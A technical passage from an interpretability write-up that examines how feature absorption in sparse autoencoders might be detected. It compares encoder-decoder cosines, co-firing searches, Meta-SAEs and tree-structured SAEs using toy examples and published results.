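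In a real SAE, the mismatch between a parent latent's encoder and decoder may be too small to notice. The decoder of latent 1085, the latent for "short", has a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, because its remaining component is about eight times as large. If that component is the child feature, the parent latent can be switched off on "short" by a small negative encoder weight on the child direction, about 0.12 times the size of its weight on the parent direction. The cosine between the parent's encoder and decoder is then 0.993. It would be 0.88 with 20 absorbed words of this kind and 0.64 with 100. The mismatch might therefore identify a parent latent with many exceptions, but it would miss one with a few.

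The child latent may show no mismatch between its encoder and decoder. Suppose both are f₁ + f₂, and the encoder has a bias of −1. The latent's activation is then 1 − 1 = 0 when only the parent feature is present and 2 − 1 = 1 when both features are present. Together with a parent latent whose encoder is f₁ − f₂, it gives full absorption and perfect reconstruction, but only the parent latent's encoder differs from its decoder.

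The choice of measure matters too. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, score each latent by the inner product of its encoder and decoder, which takes length into account as well as direction. In several SAEs the scores formed two groups, one near 1 and one near 0, and they conjecture that latents near or below 0 are uninterpretable artefacts of training. In the δ example, however, the score is 1 for both latents at every δ:

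parent latent: (f₁ − δf₂) · f₁ = 1

child latent: f₂ · (f₂ + δf₁) = 1

The score therefore can't detect this kind of absorption. Their training method, which fixes the score at 1 for every latent, wouldn't rule it out either. They report better reconstruction, fewer dead latents and more stable dictionaries, but no absorption score. Tying the weights is a stricter constraint, and in their experiments it made reconstruction worse.

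A mismatch between encoder and decoder can also be useful. A comment by k uhlig on the LessWrong forum quotes an account of trained SAEs in which encoders are offset from decoders to stop similar features from interfering with each other. For example, two features might have a cosine of 0.57 even though neither implies the other. An encoder that measures the first without reacting to the second must be at right angles to the second, so its cosine with its own decoder is √(1 − 0.57²) = 0.82.

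These are the values for δ = 0.7 in the table. Once both decoders have length 1, the weights of a clean SAE for two overlapping features are identical to those of an absorbed SAE for a parent and child. The weights are also symmetrical, so they don't show which latent would be the parent. The more frequent latent is a reasonable guess, but it would be wrong if one child made up most of the parent's occurrences.

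*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes another, less interesting cause. Some latents in a TopK SAE have decoders that point in the right direction, but they almost never fire because their encoder activations are rarely among the k largest. Researchers can exclude most of these latents by requiring a minimum firing rate.

A high cosine is equally hard to interpret. *HiPACE* reports a median encoder-decoder cosine of 0.94 for the latents it examined at layer 6 of Pythia-160m, and takes this as evidence against feature hedging. This conclusion doesn't follow if hedging adds the same unwanted component to both encoder and decoder, as it did in the toy experiments in the previous section. The value is also consistent with absorption, either with δ = 0.36 and one child as strong as its parent, or with full absorption of nine children like "short".

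### Decoders that share a direction

A search for pairs of latents with similar decoders could find absorption, because the child's decoder then contains part of the parent's, but similar decoders usually indicate related meanings, so the search would also find pairs without absorption. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) had a language model explain what each latent responds to, then measured how similar the explanations were. Across 95,206 pairs, the average similarity between explanations rose steadily with the cosine between the decoders. The pairs with the most similar decoders will therefore include near-duplicates, split latents such as upper-case and lower-case L, and siblings such as two weekdays.

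An absorbing pair may rank much lower by decoder cosine. The decoder of latent 6510, the "starts with S" latent, has a cosine of about 0.6 with the probe, and the decoder of latent 1085 has a cosine of 0.12. If the two decoders share only the probe direction, their cosine with each other is 0.6 × 0.12, or about 0.07. An SAE of width 16,000 has about 134 million pairs of latents, and if its decoder directions were random, about 36,000 pairs would have a cosine at least that high. A real dictionary would probably have more, because many of its latents are related.

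*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) objects more generally that the cosine shows only whether two latents write in similar directions, not whether they fire on the same tokens or whether one affects the other. To tell absorption from ordinary similarity, researchers also need to know when the latents fire.

### Latents that never fire together

A common way to find hierarchies is to look for high activation coverage, which is *Tree SAE*'s term for the share of the child's tokens on which the parent also fires. This search misses fully absorbed pairs, because full absorption makes the parent and child latents mutually exclusive. Coverage is 1 in the clean SAE and still 1 at δ = 0.7, where the parent fires weakly, but it drops to 0 at δ = 1, where absorption is full.

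*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) also requires the parent latent to fire at least as strongly as the child when both fire, which could detect partial absorption. At δ = 0.7, the parent fires at 0.3 and the child at 1, so the pair fails. However, a pair could also fail without absorption. Latent 1085 fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 fires on other S-words, so this pair would fail even if 6510 fired on "short" at its usual strength. Both requirements can be applied only after someone has proposed a parent and a child.

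Searching for latents that never fire together has the opposite problem, because far too many pairs qualify. Suppose a general latent fires on 1 in 100 tokens and an unrelated word latent fires on 1 in 10,000. In a sample of a million tokens, they would fire together on one token on average, and the chance that they never do is about 37%. For two unrelated word latents that each fire on 1 in 10,000 tokens, that chance is 99%. Mutual exclusivity is therefore weak evidence of absorption unless the two latents have something else in common.

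### Searching for shared effects

Researchers looked for pairs of latents in Gemma-2-2B that never fire on the same token but affect later activations in similar ways. If "starts with S" and "short" are an absorbed pair, both latents pass later layers the information that a word starts with S, but they never fire on the same word.

To measure the effects, they used a second Gemma Scope SAE at a later layer. They switched off a latent in the first SAE and recorded how much each latent in the second changed, which gave an effect vector for the latent they had switched off. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the effect vectors of pairs of latents that had not fired together.

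The two-feature example shows why this could work. Suppose the first SAE has full absorption, while the second has one clean latent for the parent and one for the child.

| Latent switched off in the first SAE | Input | Effect on a clean second SAE | Effect on a second SAE with the same absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child latent | f₁ + f₂ | Parent and child latents both fall from 1 to 0 | Only the child latent falls |
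| Parent latent | f₁ | Only the parent latent falls | Only the parent latent falls |

With a clean second SAE, and with the parent latent's change listed first, the child latent's effect vector is (1, 1) and the parent latent's is (1, 0), so their cosine is 0.71. The child latent also has an effect that the parent latent lacks, which could show which of the two is the child.

The last column outlines the researchers' proof that the method fails if both SAEs have the same absorption. Intuitively, a second SAE identical to the first adds no information. Switching off the first SAE's child latent removes f₁ + f₂ from the second SAE's input. The second SAE's child latent falls to 0, but its parent latent doesn't change because it was already off. Switching off the first SAE's parent latent affects only the parent latent in the second. The effect vectors are now (0, 1) and (1, 0), so their cosine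 is 0.

The method therefore depends on the two SAEs making different mistakes. The researchers suggest that an SAE trained on the same layer with a different random seed might be the best choice, because a later layer also reflects what the model computed in between. Different seeds produce different dictionaries, but the pressure towards absorption is the same in both, and the method would miss any word that both SAEs absorb. It might miss fewer words if the second SAE had a higher L0, since Chanin and colleagues found less absorption in less sparse SAEs.

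The results were negative. If the method worked, absorbed pairs should have had clearly higher similarity than other pairs, giving a histogram with two peaks. The histogram showed no such separation, and the researchers found pairs that looked like absorption at both ends of the distribution. The strongest effects between the two SAEs did mostly connect latents with plausibly related meanings, so the measurements were not pure noise.

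They describe three kinds of false positive:

- Some pairs seemed unrelated. Their effects may have been similar by coincidence, and more data might remove them.
- Some pairs did fire together once the researchers wrote a suitable prompt, even though they had not done so in about a million prompts. The researchers suggest asking a language model for test words. For "starts with E" and "related to pachyderms", it should come up with "elephant".
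- Some pairs consisted of two latents for single tokens, such as "Barack" and "Obama". These can never fire on the same token, but they have similar effects because they refer to the same person.

A filter might remove pairs like "Barack" and "Obama", which more data would not. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) finds single-token latents from the weights alone by comparing each decoder direction with the model's token embeddings. It selects a latent if its best-matching token matches clearly better than the second-best. In a set of SAEs for a Llama model, it found 2,872 such latents, and all fired on the predicted token at least once in 4,096 test sequences. Researchers could discard pairs in which both latents are single-token and keep pairs in which only one is, such as "short" and "starts with S". The filter may miss latents that respond to several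 spellings of a word, because "short" and "SHORT" could match almost equally well.

The negative result leaves open whether shared effects can help find absorption, because the researchers judged whether a pair was absorbed by trying a few prompts and had no reliable answers to compare the scores with. A better first test would use the letter task, where the ablation metric has already identified absorbed pairs such as latents 6510 and 1085. If those pairs don't score higher than random pairs with similar firing rates, the method is unlikely to work for unknown concepts. The researchers also propose testing the method on toy models and replacing the cosine with a measure of how much the two sets of affected latents overlap.

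The experiment also left out partial absorption and features that overlap without forming a hierarchy. "Deception" and "Monday" sometimes occur together, but neither implies the other. An SAE could activate fewer latents by learning one for deception except on Mondays, one for Mondays without deception, and one for deception on a Monday. The paper proves that these three can reconstruct the data perfectly without any two firing together. A search limited to parents and children would miss such cases, although the gap in the deception latent would be just as misleading.

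### Breaking latents into parts with Meta-SAEs

A Meta-SAE is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on a model's activations. It is trained to reconstruct each direction from a few shared parts, called meta-latents. In the δ example, it should ideally split the child latent's decoder direction, f₂ + δf₁, into the child feature f₂ and some of the parent feature f₁, without anyone having to name the parent in advance.

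Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained one on a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. It had 2,304 meta-latents, of which about four were active for each decoder direction, and it explained 55% of the variance in those directions. Some of the results look like absorbed spelling:

| Latent | Parts found by the Meta-SAE |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, words starting with capital E |
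| Rugby | Sports activities, words starting with R, Ireland, sports leagues |
| Android operating system | Mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

To test whether the parts made sense, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's parts and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, while guessing would get 20%. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of smaller SAEs trained directly on GPT-2. Replacing the meta-latents' directions with the most similar ones from such an SAE made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the meta-latents are not just a product of the second round of training.

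Not all of the parts are parents, though. "Einstein" implies "starts with E", but Android doesn't imply a Californian city, and many rugby matches have nothing to do with Ireland. An SAE may also combine features that have no hierarchy. In an example from Leask and colleagues, an SAE can represent three colours and three shapes with six latents, two active for each object, or with nine latents such as "blue square", one active for each object. A Meta-SAE might split "blue square" into "blue" and "square", but the SAE may have no general "blue" latent that could have a gap.

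Finding "starts with E" inside the Einstein latent is therefore only half the evidence for absorption. The original SAE must also have a latent for "starts with E", and that latent must be off or unusually weak on "Einstein". Researchers can check this by finding the latent whose decoder is most similar to the meta-latent and looking at its activations on the tokens where the Einstein latent fires. Leask and colleagues didn't run this check because they wanted to know whether latents can be broken down.

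Meta-SAEs could also miss small absorbed components. A component with a cosine of 0.12, as in the "short" latent, accounts for about 1.4% (0.12²) of the decoder direction's squared length. A Meta-SAE uses about four parts per latent and leaves nearly half the variance unexplained, so it could easily omit a component this small. Meta-SAEs do sometimes recover spelling, as with the letters found in "Einstein" and "Rugby", but nobody seems to have measured what share of known absorbed pairs they find.

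Chanin and colleagues were particularly hopeful that work on Meta-SAEs might solve or reduce absorption. *MetaSAEs* (2026) tries something similar by jointly training a main SAE with 20,480 latents and a Meta-SAE with 1,800. It penalises the main SAE for any decoder direction that the Meta-SAE can easily reconstruct. This should discourage a decoder direction such as f₂ + δf₁, but it would also push apart features that the model itself stores in overlapping directions.

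### Similarity scores for a whole dictionary

Some measures give an SAE a single score for how much its latents have in common. Bussmann and colleagues trained Meta-SAEs on their largest dictionaries and found that the Meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in BatchTopK decoders but only 42% in Matryoshka decoders. The Matryoshka SAE also had less absorption on the first-letter task, about a tenth as much as the BatchTopK SAE. The gap in explained variance is far smaller, so most of what the Meta-SAEs explain is probably not absorption.

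*Tree SAE* uses average maximum decoder similarity to measure how far latents combine several features. This is the highest cosine between each latent's decoder and any other latent's decoder, averaged over the dictionary. In the two-feature example, the score rises from 0 in the clean SAE to 0.71 under full absorption. In a large SAE, however, the latent most similar to "short" is more likely to be one for a related word, such as "brief", than the one for "starts with S". The maximum then does not reflect the absorbed component. The score also tends to rise with width, because each latent has more possible neighbours.

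Averaging over all pairs avoids the first problem but weakens the evidence for absorption. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that if the true features are at right angles, mixing one of them into several latents raises the average absolute cosine above 0. Absorption has this effect, but so does an L0 that is too low. Absorption may also add very little to the average. If each of the 26 letters had 100 absorbing latents, each with a cosine of 0.07 with its letter's main latent, those 2,600 pairs would add only about 0.000001 to the average over 134 million pairs. Random directions alone would give an average of about 0.017.

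These scores may still help compare SAEs of the same width and L0, but a low score doesn't mean that a particular latent can be trusted. OrtSAE reduced absorption by penalising similar decoder directions during training. This shows that decoder similarity and absorption are related, but not that similarity can identify the absorbed pairs.

*HiPACE* examines decoders using families of words from WordNet, such as fruit with apple, banana and pear. It estimates directions for the parent and each child from the model's activations, measures how well the SAE's decoder directions match them, and subtracts the children's average score from the parent's. The original plan was to test individual latents, but family size dominated those results, so the paper tests whole families instead. On families held out from the design of the test, the differences followed the order its theory predicts, with rank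 correlations of −0.605 at layer 6 of Pythia-160m and −0.914 at layer 11. Randomly assembled families did not reproduce this.

*HiPACE* uses "absorption" to mean that child latents collapse into a shared family direction, so the dictionary loses the latents for apple and pear rather than the one for fruit. It doesn't measure whether a parent latent fails to fire on some examples of its concept, and it needs WordNet to supply the families. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* has a language model write rules such as "starts with b" for groups of tokens. These rules could name unknown parents, but the paper still uses labelled letter probes to check for absorption.

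## Building a candidate hierarchy and testing it

An SAE's weights don't reliably identify absorbed pairs, but researchers can still use the SAE to find candidate parent features that nobody had thought to test. They can then label examples of a candidate parent and test it the same way as first letters. The search doesn't have to find every child. With a list of S-words, for example, the test can detect absorption on "short" even if the search never linked "short" to "starts with S".

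Shared effects and Meta-SAEs could both supply candidates, but the usual method is simpler and compares the tokens on which latents fire.

### Why containment misses the worst cases

Researchers usually propose a parent-child pair when the parent fires on most of the child's tokens (high coverage). Using this criterion to search for absorption is circular, because absorption removes the co-firing that would reveal the pair.

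Suppose a sample of 10,000 tokens contains 800 that start with S, including 40 forms of "short". The threshold for proposing a pair is 0.9.

| | No absorption | Parent off on half of the "short" tokens | Parent off on all "short" tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Short" latent fires | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| "Starts with S" latent fires | 800 | 780 | 760 |
| Both fire | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Both expected to fire by chance | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
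| Coverage | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Search proposes the pair | Yes | No | No |

When absorption is complete, the parent and child latents fire together less often than two unrelated latents would, so the search discards the pairs with the most absorption and keeps those with none.

This also biases any absorption rate calculated from the remaining pairs. If an SAE has 100 true pairs, 30 fully absorbed and 70 clean, a containment search returns only the clean ones. The absorption rate measured on those 70 pairs would be 0%, although the true rate is 30%.

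A labelled test avoids much of this bias because it needs only the parent. The "starts with S" latent may still cover the latents for "sun" and "sand", and those pairs are enough to suggest the concept. The search fails completely only when nearly every child that has its own latent absorbs the parent.

### Hierarchies found in image models

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* used containment to build hierarchies for six types of SAE. It trained the SAEs, each with about 6,144 latents, on image representations from three models: CLIP, which learned from images and captions; DINOv2, which learned from images alone; and Gemma-4 E2B, which handles both text and images.

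For CLIP and DINOv2, the team used 500,000 images to build the hierarchies and another 500,000 to evaluate them. They linked two latents when coverage was at least 0.9, giving more weight to images on which the child fired strongly. They then removed very small groups, latents with too many children, and links that a longer path already implied. One of the six designs, the hierarchical SAE (H-SAE), has a built-in tree, so the team didn't need to search for one.

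| SAE trained on CLIP | Latents in the hierarchy | Latents with children |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 225 |
| Matryoshka, nested widths | 1,012 | 99 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity levels | 3,341 | 1,372 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 |

Matching-pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones left over. This makes similar latents less likely to fire together, so the search found no hierarchy. On GPT-2's first-letter task, however, *Tree SAE* found significantly more absorption in matching-pursuit SAEs than in TopK SAEs. The two results come from different models and data, but they show how an empty hierarchy could be mistaken for an absence of absorption.

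The team also tried masked cosine similarity, which compares the two latents' activations on inputs where the child fires. This produced a matching-pursuit hierarchy of 504 latents, in which the parent fired on about 12% of the child's images. But the child was more specific than the parent in only 3% of the links, so few of them looked like real hierarchies. Relaxing the co-firing requirement can therefore bring back low-coverage pairs that aren't meaningful.

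#### Absorption in pairs that still fire together

The threshold limits how much full absorption the evaluation can find, but it leaves room for what the team calls soft absorption, in which the parent's activation falls as the child's rises. The earlier two-feature algebra produces this pattern. With δ = 0.7 and a parent feature of strength 1, the parent latent fires at

1 − 0.7 × (strength of the child feature)

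This gives 0.72 when the child has strength 0.4, 0.44 at 0.8 and 0.16 at 1.2.

To look for soft absorption, the team calculated the rank correlation between each parent's activation and that of its most active child, using images on which at least one child fired. The average correlation was positive for every type of SAE that had a hierarchy, but each type also had many parents with negative correlations. Matryoshka SAEs had less full absorption but still showed soft absorption.

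A negative correlation doesn't prove that the child latent has taken over the parent's direction. A close-up of a racket might contain strong evidence for "racket" and weak evidence for "tennis", so the model's representation could produce the same correlation without absorption. Measuring how strongly the model represents "tennis" in each image would require a probe trained on labeled data.

The evaluation used one labelled taxonomy, the ImageNet-1k image categories, but only to check its scoring methods. With the true class labels in place of latents, the child was more specific than the parent in 94% of links, and the average similarity between siblings was 0.86. These results support the scores for specificity and sibling similarity, but they can't validate the scores related to absorption because true class labels have no gaps.

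Some of the learned groups would also fail a taxonomy check. One CLIP hierarchy placed swimming pools and billiards tables under "pool", probably because the captions use the same word for both. Another placed angels with birds. Latents that fire together may represent things that share a name or look alike but belong to different categories.

### What the 99.6% result measures

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, also built hierarchies from containment, but in language models. They trained separate SAEs at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and found 51 latents that remained recognisable through most of the model's training. They linked broad latents to narrower ones that fired on many of the same tokens.

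The part of the hierarchy built around the 51 latents had 916 links. Stecher and colleagues classed 99.6% as predictive, meaning the broad latent helps predict where the narrow one fires, and only 0.4%, about four links, as taxonomic. They present this as evidence that the hierarchy isn't the kind in which absorption occurs.

Their criterion can't support that conclusion. For each pair of latents, they listed the eight tokens on which each latent fired most strongly and called the link taxonomic if the two lists shared at least four tokens. The average overlap was 0.056, or less than half a token out of eight.

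A true parent and child can easily fail this test. The top tokens for "short" might be eight forms of that word, while those for "starts with S" could come from thousands of S-words. If the parent's eight were a random draw from the 2,860 S tokens in the layer 12 file discussed earlier, the expected overlap would be 8 × 8/2,860, or about 0.02 tokens, so the pair would almost certainly count as predictive even with perfect containment. Full absorption would reduce the overlap to zero, so a low overlap is not evidence against absorption.

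The test is also harder to pass when the parent is broader, which could explain part of the difference between the 916 links and the 3,409 links elsewhere in the hierarchy, 95.2% of which were predictive. Broad latents were much more likely to persist through training, so the 51 may have failed more often simply because they fire on more kinds of token.

Two other choices limit what the study can show about absorption. It linked latents only if they fired together much more often than chance, which excludes fully absorbed pairs before classification begins. It also linked latents in SAEs at different layers, whereas absorption happens between latents in the same SAE because they jointly reconstruct one activation vector. The SAEs were also trained on little data, at most about 256,000 tokens each, compared with 500 million in *SAEBench*.

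The conclusion that many links are not taxonomic may still be right. One broad latent fired on words that introduce a sentence, such as "Although" and "Despite". One of the latents below it fired on "crime", "brew", "played" and "crowned", which are not sentence openers. Stecher and colleagues considered only three of the latents below it to be real specialisations. This inspection is better evidence than the 99.6%, but it covers a single example. A stronger test would compare all the tokens each latent fires on and have people judge whether one concept implies the other.

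### SAEs trained to have a tree

Researchers can build links into the SAE instead of searching for them after training. *Tree SAE* does this and proposes a stricter definition of a parent-child pair, because many unrelated pairs meet the coverage criterion.

In one of its examples, a latent fired on about 20% of tokens without any clear meaning. It had perfect coverage of most of the more selective latents, so a containment search would make it the parent of almost everything. In another, a latent for time expressions such as "today" and "morning" covered a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it also fired on those words, though only very weakly.

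#### The reconstruction condition

*Tree SAE* therefore adds a reconstruction condition. It trains a probe to tell the tokens on which the child fires from all other tokens, and uses the probe direction as an estimate of the child's true direction, *d\**. If *d_p* and *d_c* are the decoder directions of the parent and child latents, the score is

min(d\* · d_c, d\* · d_p)

A high score means that both latents help to write the child's concept. The political latent scored low with the time latent as its parent, while two latents for specific kinds of time expression scored high.

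This score could help find absorbed pairs because, unlike coverage, it doesn't depend on co-firing. In the two-feature example, if most other tokens lack the parent feature f₁, the probe for the child points roughly along f₁ + f₂.

| | Child's decoder, scaled to length 1 | d\* · d_c | d\* · d_p | Reconstruction score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | f₂ | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Fully absorbed | (f₁ + f₂)/√2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |

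The result depends on the probe's negative examples. If the negatives were all other S-words, the probe for "short" would point along f₂ alone. Its dot product with the "starts with S" decoder would be zero, so the score would rule out a correct pair.

Using the reconstruction score without coverage also reintroduces false positives. For a latent that fires on "Monday", the probe matched a latent for numerical prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" more closely than the latent for time. *Tree SAE* requires both conditions for this reason, and its definition therefore still excludes fully absorbed pairs.

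#### Training and the hierarchy measure

A Tree SAE arranges its latents in two or four levels and assigns each latent a parent, which is either a latent from an earlier level or an artificial root. A child can fire only if its parent does, while a latent under the root can fire freely. Training minimises the sum of the errors in reconstructing the activation vector from the first level alone, from the first two levels together, and so on.

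With the parent in the first level and the child in the second, the input f₁ + f₂ gives the following squared errors:

| Parent latent | First level | Both levels | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires at 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fires at 0.3, child supplies the rest | 1.49 | 0 | 1.49 |
| Off, so the child is also off | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The training loss therefore discourages both partial and full absorption if the tree links the right latents. The links may be poor at first, so the method periodically finds latents that have stopped firing and moves them to parents with large accumulated errors. Many latents are still dead at the end of training, and some of the learned pairs fail the reconstruction condition.

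The main experiments used SAEs with 24,576 latents, trained on 500 million tokens of activations from layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, with L0 values from 32 to 80. To score a hierarchy, the team sampled 100 parents and trained a probe for each proposed child. A parent-child pair passed if both of its decoder directions were among the SAE's five best matches to the child's probe. Substantially more pairs passed in Tree SAEs than in TopK, Matryoshka or matching-pursuit SAEs. The tree's own links were also slightly more accurate than links found by searching the same SAE for latents that fire together.

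The top-five rule could reject real parents whose direction makes up only a small part of the child's representation. For example, it could reject "starts with S" as the parent of "short", because the main S latent's decoder is probably only slightly similar to the "short" latent's decoder.

#### First-letter absorption in trees

On the first-letter task, Tree SAEs had clearly less absorption than TopK SAEs at every L0 tested. With 6,144 latents, they also had less than Matryoshka SAEs, but with 49,152 the two were roughly equal. The nested loss probably accounts for most of the improvement over TopK SAEs, because Matryoshka SAEs do about as well with a similar loss and without making a child's firing depend on its parent's.

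The tree can't rule out absorption, because it only prevents a latent from firing without its learned parent. The word "short" both starts with S and is an adjective, but a latent can have only one parent in the tree. If the tree puts the "short" latent under "adjective", the latent can still absorb "starts with S".

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) uses a more rigid tree. Its H-SAE attaches a small SAE with 16 or 64 sublatents to each top-level latent. On a given token, 32 top-level latents can fire, and each can activate one of its sublatents. The loss also includes a small penalty for the error that remains when the top level reconstructs the activations without the sublatents.

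On *SAEBench*'s first-letter test, H-SAEs trained on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B had less absorption than ordinary TopK SAEs, and their absorption rose more slowly with width.

Sixteen sublatents can't cover the thousands of words that start with S, so many of those words must have their own top-level latents or sublatents under other parents. Those latents could still absorb the starts-with-S feature, so a fair absorption score for an H-SAE has to include both the sublatents and the top level.

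Forcing latents into a tree also doesn't guarantee that the tree is meaningful. Muchane and colleagues show readable examples, such as a "marriage" latent with sublatents for divorce and engagement. But when *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* trained H-SAEs on images, the child was almost never more specific than its parent, and many children had no clear meaning. The difference could be due to the kind of data or to the size of those H-SAEs, which had only 361 top-level latents.

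*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes another approach, in which Luo and colleagues learned the latents together with the links between them to produce a "feature forest".

### Candidates that don't depend on co-firing in one SAE

A narrow SAE may have no room for a "short" latent, so its "starts with S" latent has less reason to skip that word. Researchers can therefore compare the wide SAE's "short" latent with the parent latents from both SAEs:

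| Parent latent | Fires on the 40 "short" tokens | Coverage of the wide SAE's "short" latent |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" in the narrow SAE | 40 | 1 |
| "Starts with S" in the wide SAE | 0 | 0 |

High coverage by the narrow SAE's parent suggests a parent-child pair, and the drop in coverage in the wide SAE suggests absorption. The "Lily" example from Bussmann and colleagues and the "ab" example from Peng and colleagues had this pattern, but neither team measured how reliably such a comparison finds absorption.

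To apply this method to a whole dictionary, researchers would need to match each narrow latent to its counterpart in the wide SAE. Decoder similarity is a reasonable way to match them, because in the simple case absorption leaves the parent's decoder intact. The method would miss parents that the narrow SAE doesn't represent and words that both SAEs absorb. It could also produce false positives from hedging, since a narrow parent latent may fire on a correlated concept that isn't a real child.

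Researchers could also avoid the circularity by using written descriptions of latents. A language model could describe each latent from its strongest examples, and researchers could match the descriptions to a taxonomy such as WordNet. If one latent is described as "birds" and another as "chickens", researchers can use the taxonomy to pair them as a candidate parent and child, even if the two never fire together. Such descriptions can miss exceptions, but that helps here because a latent for every bird except chickens would probably still be described as "birds", which is the parent researchers need to test.

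The descriptions still need checking. In the image study, an automatic method named one latent "asheville" although it mainly fired on birds against an open sky. Stecher and colleagues had a second language model describe 20 latents without seeing the first model's descriptions, and the two agreed on the concept for 18. But both models saw the same strongest examples, so they could share a mistake. WordNet also doesn't include many things that latents represent, such as first letters or ways to begin a sentence.

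### From a candidate to an absorption score

The full procedure starts with a suggestion from the SAE, but the labels must come from somewhere else.

1. Choose a latent that seems to represent a general concept, and write a rule that someone could apply without seeing the SAE, such as "names a musical instrument".
2. Have a language model generate members, non-members and sentences from the rule. Have a person or a second model label each word in context.
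3. Divide the data by word, so that every form of "violin" is on the same side. Train the probe on some words and test it on the others.
4. Find the main latents, and report their precision and recall. Each added main latent should fire on several different members.
5. Run the projection metric on the held-out words. Run the ablation metric too if the model can answer reliably in one token.
6. Repeat the projection test with a random direction.

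Step 2 can reintroduce the circularity. If the examples come from the parent latent's strongest activations, the list will omit the words that latent misses. Training the parent's probe on those activations would cause the same problem, because the probe would be trained to label "violin" as not an instrument whenever the latent fails to fire on it. *Tree SAE*'s probes are less vulnerable because they use the child's activations, which remain correct under absorption in the simple case.

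Small denominators can be a particular problem with random directions, so researchers can set a minimum projection or replace the random direction with a probe trained on a random group of words. The randomly assembled families in *HiPACE* are a similar control.

Small categories also limit what this comparison can show. The intervals for Dvořák's capitalisation rate and its random baseline overlapped even with 130 tokens, and many categories have fewer common members than that.

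Researchers who try many candidates also need to choose their thresholds before the final test. *HiPACE* fixed its statistic before testing it on held-out families, where the correlations were slightly weaker than the −0.681 and −0.933 on the first set.

Most of these steps have some evidence behind them, though much of it comes from letters.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Proposing parents from co-firing | Tests of whether the pairs make sense, but not of how many known absorbed parents the search finds |
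| Proposing parents from a narrow SAE or descriptions | Individual examples and a small check of descriptions |
| Generating and labelling examples with a language model | A suggestion from the shared-effect experiment, with no absorption test |
| Training the probe on some words and testing on others | Used for letters, but not for concept families |
| Finding the main latents | Used for letters, concept families and capitalisation |
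| Running both metrics | Used for letters and capitalisation |
| Comparing with a random direction | Used for capitalisation |

No one seems to have published a run of the whole procedure. The letter task would be a good first trial because the answers are known. Researchers could hide the letter labels during the search and count how many of the 26 parents the search finds. They could then generate the word lists with a language model and check whether the resulting absorption rates match those from the true labels. If the search finds only letters with little absorption, it will probably miss the worst cases among unknown concepts too.
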